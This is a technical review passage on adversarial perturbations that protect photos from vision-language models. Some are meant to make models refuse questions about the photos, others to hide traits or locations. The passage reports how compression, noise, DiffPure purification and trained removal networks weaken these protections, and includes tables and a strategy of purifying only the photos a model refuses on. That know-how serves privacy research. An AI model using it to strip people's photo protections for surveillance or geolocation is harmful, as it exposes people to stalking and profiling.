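A JPEG file stores each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of standard patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The encoder rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step fixed for that pattern. Finer patterns mostly have larger steps, because people are less likely to notice errors in them. In the brightness table that many programs use, the step for the finest pattern is 99 at quality 50 and about 20 at quality 90. The steps for the coarsest patterns are 10 to 16 at quality 50 and 2 or 3 at quality 90.

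Random noise that moves each pixel by 8 colour steps gives each of these patterns a typical strength of 8. In a clear sky, which has no fine detail, the encoder usually rounds the finest pattern to zero at either quality, because 8 is less than half of 20. Quality 90 leaves the coarse patterns almost intact, but quality 50 distorts them badly.

Shrinking a photo averages out fine detail in the perturbation but leaves coarser patterns, and blurring has much the same effect. Shrinking and cropping also shift the perturbation relative to the grid of patches that the vision encoder reads, so values tuned for one patch may end up in another.

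### Compression and resizing by a platform

Xing and colleagues compressed and resized photos protected by PrivMark, then showed them to LLaVA-1.5, the model they had computed the perturbations on. The budget was 26/255:

| Change to the protected photo | Trait mentions removed | Direct questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 72.7% |
| Resizing to 0.9× | 57.1% | 71.2% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 50.5% | 44.8% |
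| JPEG, quality 50 | 29.4% | 23.7% |

Mild compression reduced the refusal rate by more than a third, but the rate for descriptions by only about a sixth. One possible reason is that a refusal depends on the first few words, so a small loss of protection can be enough to make the model answer. A description can reveal one more trait and still leave out the others.

Some protection remained even at quality 50, since LLaVA-1.5 refuses only 2.8% of direct questions about unaltered photos. Lost detail probably doesn't explain the remaining 29.4% in the descriptions, because blurring or pixelating unprotected photos removed at most 1.5% of the trait mentions on this model.

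These results come from a large perturbation budget. A perturbation at 8/255 is less than a third as strong and goes through the same rounding steps, so it may well lose more. The resizing test was also very mild compared with a platform that shrinks a phone photo from 4,000 to 1,080 pixels wide, or 0.27× its original width. Xing and colleagues didn't test blurring or cropping.

Wang and colleagues' diffusion method redraws a photo to hide its location. To test conditions closer to real sharing, they resized protected photos to 1,080 pixels and compressed them at JPEG quality 85. GPT-5's average location error rose from 194 to 208 km and Claude Opus 4.5's from 135 to 161 km, so they conclude that such handling slightly strengthens the protection.

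At the finest scale, the change was in the opposite direction. Claude Opus 4.5 located none of the protected photos within 1 km before this handling and 10% afterwards, and GPT-5 went from none to 3.3%. These increases represent three photos and one photo in a sample of about 30. The test suggests that ordinary sharing doesn't eliminate the protection, but it can't show whether sharing strengthens or weakens it.

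Liu and colleagues compressed and blurred GeoShield-protected photos at various strengths. They report that location errors stayed well above those for unprotected photos at every strength, but they give the values only in a chart. Heavy blur makes any photo harder to locate, so the fair comparison is with an unprotected photo blurred by the same amount. GeoShield's search uses random crops, which may help its patterns survive resizing.

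### Noise, purification and retraining

Shao and colleagues tested what a determined opponent could do to ImageProtector's refusals on LLaVA-1.5. One countermeasure was random noise, and another was DiffPure, a purification method from 2022 that adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model rebuild a clean version. They measured accuracy on unprotected images that had gone through the same processing:

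| Countermeasure | Refusal rate | Accuracy on unprotected images |
|---|---|---|
| None | above 90% | 92% |
| Noise, σ = 0.02 | nearly 0% | about 80% |
| DiffPure, one step | below 20% | 82% |
| DiffPure, two steps | nearly 0% | 78% |

Noise with a σ of 0.02 typically changes each value by about 5 colour steps, which is less than ImageProtector's limit of 8. A linear model of perturbations can't explain why such weak noise removes so much of the protection. In the earlier example, where a designed change moved a score by 4.7, this noise would typically move it by about 0.008. The refusals must depend on something more easily disrupted than a large sum of small effects. The search probably settles on a pattern that works only when nearly every value is exact, because it runs on the same pixels for hundreds of rounds.

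The accuracy column is best read as an upper limit on the accuracy a stranger could get, because a weakened perturbation may still cause wrong answers after the refusals have stopped. Shao and colleagues don't report accuracy on protected photos after processing.

They also tried adversarial training, which means fine-tuning the model on protected images so that it learns to answer anyway. After three epochs (passes through the training data), LLaVA-1.5 still refused about 60% of the time, and its accuracy had dropped significantly. This is weak evidence that the protection survives retraining, because the experiment used only 50 image-question pairs for training and another 50 for testing. With so small a test set, the 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. They also fine-tuned only the projector and the language model, not the vision encoder, where the perturbation first takes effect.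 A company with thousands of protected images could retrain much more thoroughly.

### Whether the lost accuracy deters anyone

Shao and colleagues argue that these countermeasures don't defeat ImageProtector, because they lower the model's accuracy or add computing time. They call noise an insufficient defence, for example, because it lowers accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

The argument works for a service that has to treat every image alike. Suppose someone has 100,000 photos, 1,000 of them protected, and asks one question about each. If accuracy is 92% on ordinary photos and 3% on protected ones, the model gives about 91,100 correct answers. If noise is added to every photo to defeat the protection, the model gives only about 80,000, because it loses far more correct answers on ordinary photos than it recovers on protected ones.

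But a collector could process only the photos that the model refuses to answer questions about. LLaVA-1.5 refused none of the questions about unaltered VQAv2 images, so for similar images a refusal is a sign of protection. This approach would keep the 91,100 correct answers and could add up to 800 more. DiffPure also adds little computing, lengthening the model's response time by 8% for one step and 13% for two.

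The lost accuracy is therefore a weak deterrent against anyone who looks at the refusals. It may be enough against someone who runs a standard program over a million photos and ignores the failures. It is a stronger deterrent when the protection causes wrong answers, because an answer that names the wrong town doesn't show the collector which photos to process.

### Purifying redrawn photos and training images

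Purification can remove much of the protection from photos redrawn by a diffusion model. DiffPure reduced GPT-5's average error on the photos protected by Wang and colleagues from 194 to 50 km, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 135 to 43 km. The errors for the untouched originals were 20 and 17 km, respectively.

Wang and colleagues report that after purification, the protection's effect on GPT-5 is still 4.75 times the unprotected baseline. That ratio measures how far the model's guesses moved. Their distance from the true location is only about 2.5 times as great for purified protected photos as for untouched originals. The published figures for purified, unprotected photos on GPT-5 can't all be right, because a median error of 5.3 km would put at least half of the guesses within 25 km, and the paper reports only 30%.

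At 1 km, purification helped Claude Opus 4.5 much more than GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 went from locating none of the protected photos to locating 13.3% of them, compared with 23.3% of the untouched originals. GPT-5 reached only 3.3%, probably because purification makes it less precise even on unprotected photos. These are again differences of a few photos.

Combining several models was less effective at removing the protection than purification in these tests. When GPT-5.4 merged the answers of five closed models, the average error was still about seven times the error for unprotected photos.

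*DP²-VL*, which protects photos of a person against fine-tuning, offers a more detailed comparison. The owner protects every training photo at 8/255, and the attacker processes the photos before training LLaVA-1.5 on them. With unprotected photos, the trained model identified the person 94.0% of the time. These are the rates for protected photos with brief prompts:

| Processing before training | Person identified |
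|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Resizing | 3.3% |
| Light blur (3 × 3 pixels) | 15.2% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 16.5% |
| Cropping | 18.9% |
| Noise, σ of 5 colour steps | 20.1% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 24.4% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 28.2% |
| Stronger blur (5 × 5 pixels) | 32.4% |

None of these came close to undoing the protection, although several raised the identification rate tenfold or more. More processing sometimes lowered the rate, to 15.0% when the noise was doubled and to 22.3% with 250 steps of DiffPure, presumably because it also damaged the face.

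Miao and colleagues name purification as the main weakness, but plain blur worked slightly better in their test. They noticed that a model trained on heavily blurred photos tends to repeat what it memorised regardless of the picture, so some of the 32.4% may be correct by chance. They don't report results for unprotected photos processed the same way, which would show how much of the gap between 32.4% and 94.0% comes from the perturbation.

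### Training over random transformations

The usual remedy is to include the expected damage in the search. Researchers call this expectation over transformation (EOT). If $T$ is a randomly chosen operation, such as compression, blurring, resizing or cropping, the owner solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[ L\big(T(x+\delta)\big) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

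In each round, the program applies several random operations to the current image, computes a gradient through each one, and averages the gradients. JPEG's rounding gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. *VEIL-PGD* therefore rounds when it computes the loss but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient.

Suppose a fine pattern lowers the loss by 5 in the saved file but by nothing after compression, while a coarser one lowers it by 3 in the saved file and 2.6 after compression. An ordinary search tests only the saved file, so it selects the fine pattern. If half of the random draws involve compression, the fine pattern lowers the loss by 2.5 on average and the coarser one by 2.8, so the search selects the coarser one.

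This makes the protection weaker or more visible. In the example, the coarser pattern is weaker than the fine one in the untouched file. If its effect grows in proportion to its amplitude, it would need a budget of about 13/255 instead of 8/255 to match the fine pattern. JPEG also discards the details that people are least likely to notice, so a pattern that survives it tends to be easier to see. Very smooth changes, which look like ordinary shading, may be an exception.

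The tests so far don't isolate the effect of making the perturbation robust to transformations. *VEIL-PGD* reports two settings with a budget of 6/255, both trained over transformations and tested after JPEG compression at quality 85. The less visible setting cut LPIPS from 0.134 to 0.023, but the share of photos that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash mislabelled also fell, from 45.2% (33 photos) to 35.6% (26 photos). This comparison shows a trade-off between strength and visibility. Measuring the effect of robustness itself would require a version trained without transformations.

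The same comparison is missing for *DP²-VL*, which also trains over transformations. Its results show that even compression can still weaken perturbations trained this way. Xing and colleagues suggest this training for PrivMark but haven't tried it. Using four random transformations per round would also raise ImageProtector's computing time from 45.6 GPU-minutes per photo to about three GPU-hours.

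Purification is harder to include in the search for a perturbation than compression is. Wang and colleagues propose adding a smooth approximation of the purifier to the search, but leave that for later work. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), which concerns image generators, points out that a diffusion model's output is unpredictable at the fine scale of these perturbations, so a search through the purifier has little stable output to optimize against.

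### A fixed photo and changing tools

The owner computes the perturbation against the models and removal tools available at the time, and can't update copies that strangers have already saved. A stranger can try again with each new model or tool and has to succeed only once. If there were a 20% chance each year that something new defeated the perturbation, it would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years.

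Shao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested DiffPure, which adds the same amount of noise to every image. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) presents a newer tool, DiffCAP, which searches for the smallest amount that works on each image. In tests with three models and six datasets, DiffCAP consistently beat earlier methods at captioning and question answering. Adding less noise should also destroy less detail, so a stranger who removes the protection today may lose less accuracy than the ten points LLaVA-1.5 lost after one step of DiffPure.

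The models also change. Xing and colleagues call their results on closed models archival because a later version under the same product name may answer differently. They also leave open whether an opponent with full access to the model could find a change that cancels the perturbation. They say that calling PrivMark a privacy guarantee would go beyond what they measured.

Protection for artworks has a longer history, in which attacks and defenses have alternated. *Glaze* (2023) introduced a free program that perturbs an artist's pictures to stop image generators from copying the style. The paper reports that the perturbation withstood pixel smoothing, but lists staying future-proof as an inherent challenge. According to *GLEAN* (2024), DiffPure and an attack based on noisy upscaling later showed promise against Glaze, and Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which they claimed was more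 resistant. *GLEAN* also reports promising results from a removal network trained on pictures protected with version 2.1.

By 2025, people could remove perturbations with a system trained for the task instead of general-purpose cleaning. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, which is trained to detect and reconstruct the perturbations of Glaze and of Nightshade, a related tool that spoils pictures as training data. According to the 2025 paper on purification-resistant protection, existing perturbations are largely ineffective when someone purifies the images before fine-tuning a generator on them.

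These tools target image generators, so their record doesn't show how often protection fails against vision-language models. But *GLEAN* and LightShed exploit a weakness that isn't specific to generators. A public protection tool leaves similar traces in many pictures, and a network can learn to recognise them. PrivMark may be more vulnerable than most methods, because its searches all start from nearly the same pattern. An update like Glaze 2.1 helps only the pictures that people protect afterwards.

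Temporary protection can still be worth having if the information goes out of date. The location of two friends on a terrace is most useful to a stalker that same evening, but a photo someone takes from their own front door reveals their address for as long as they live there.
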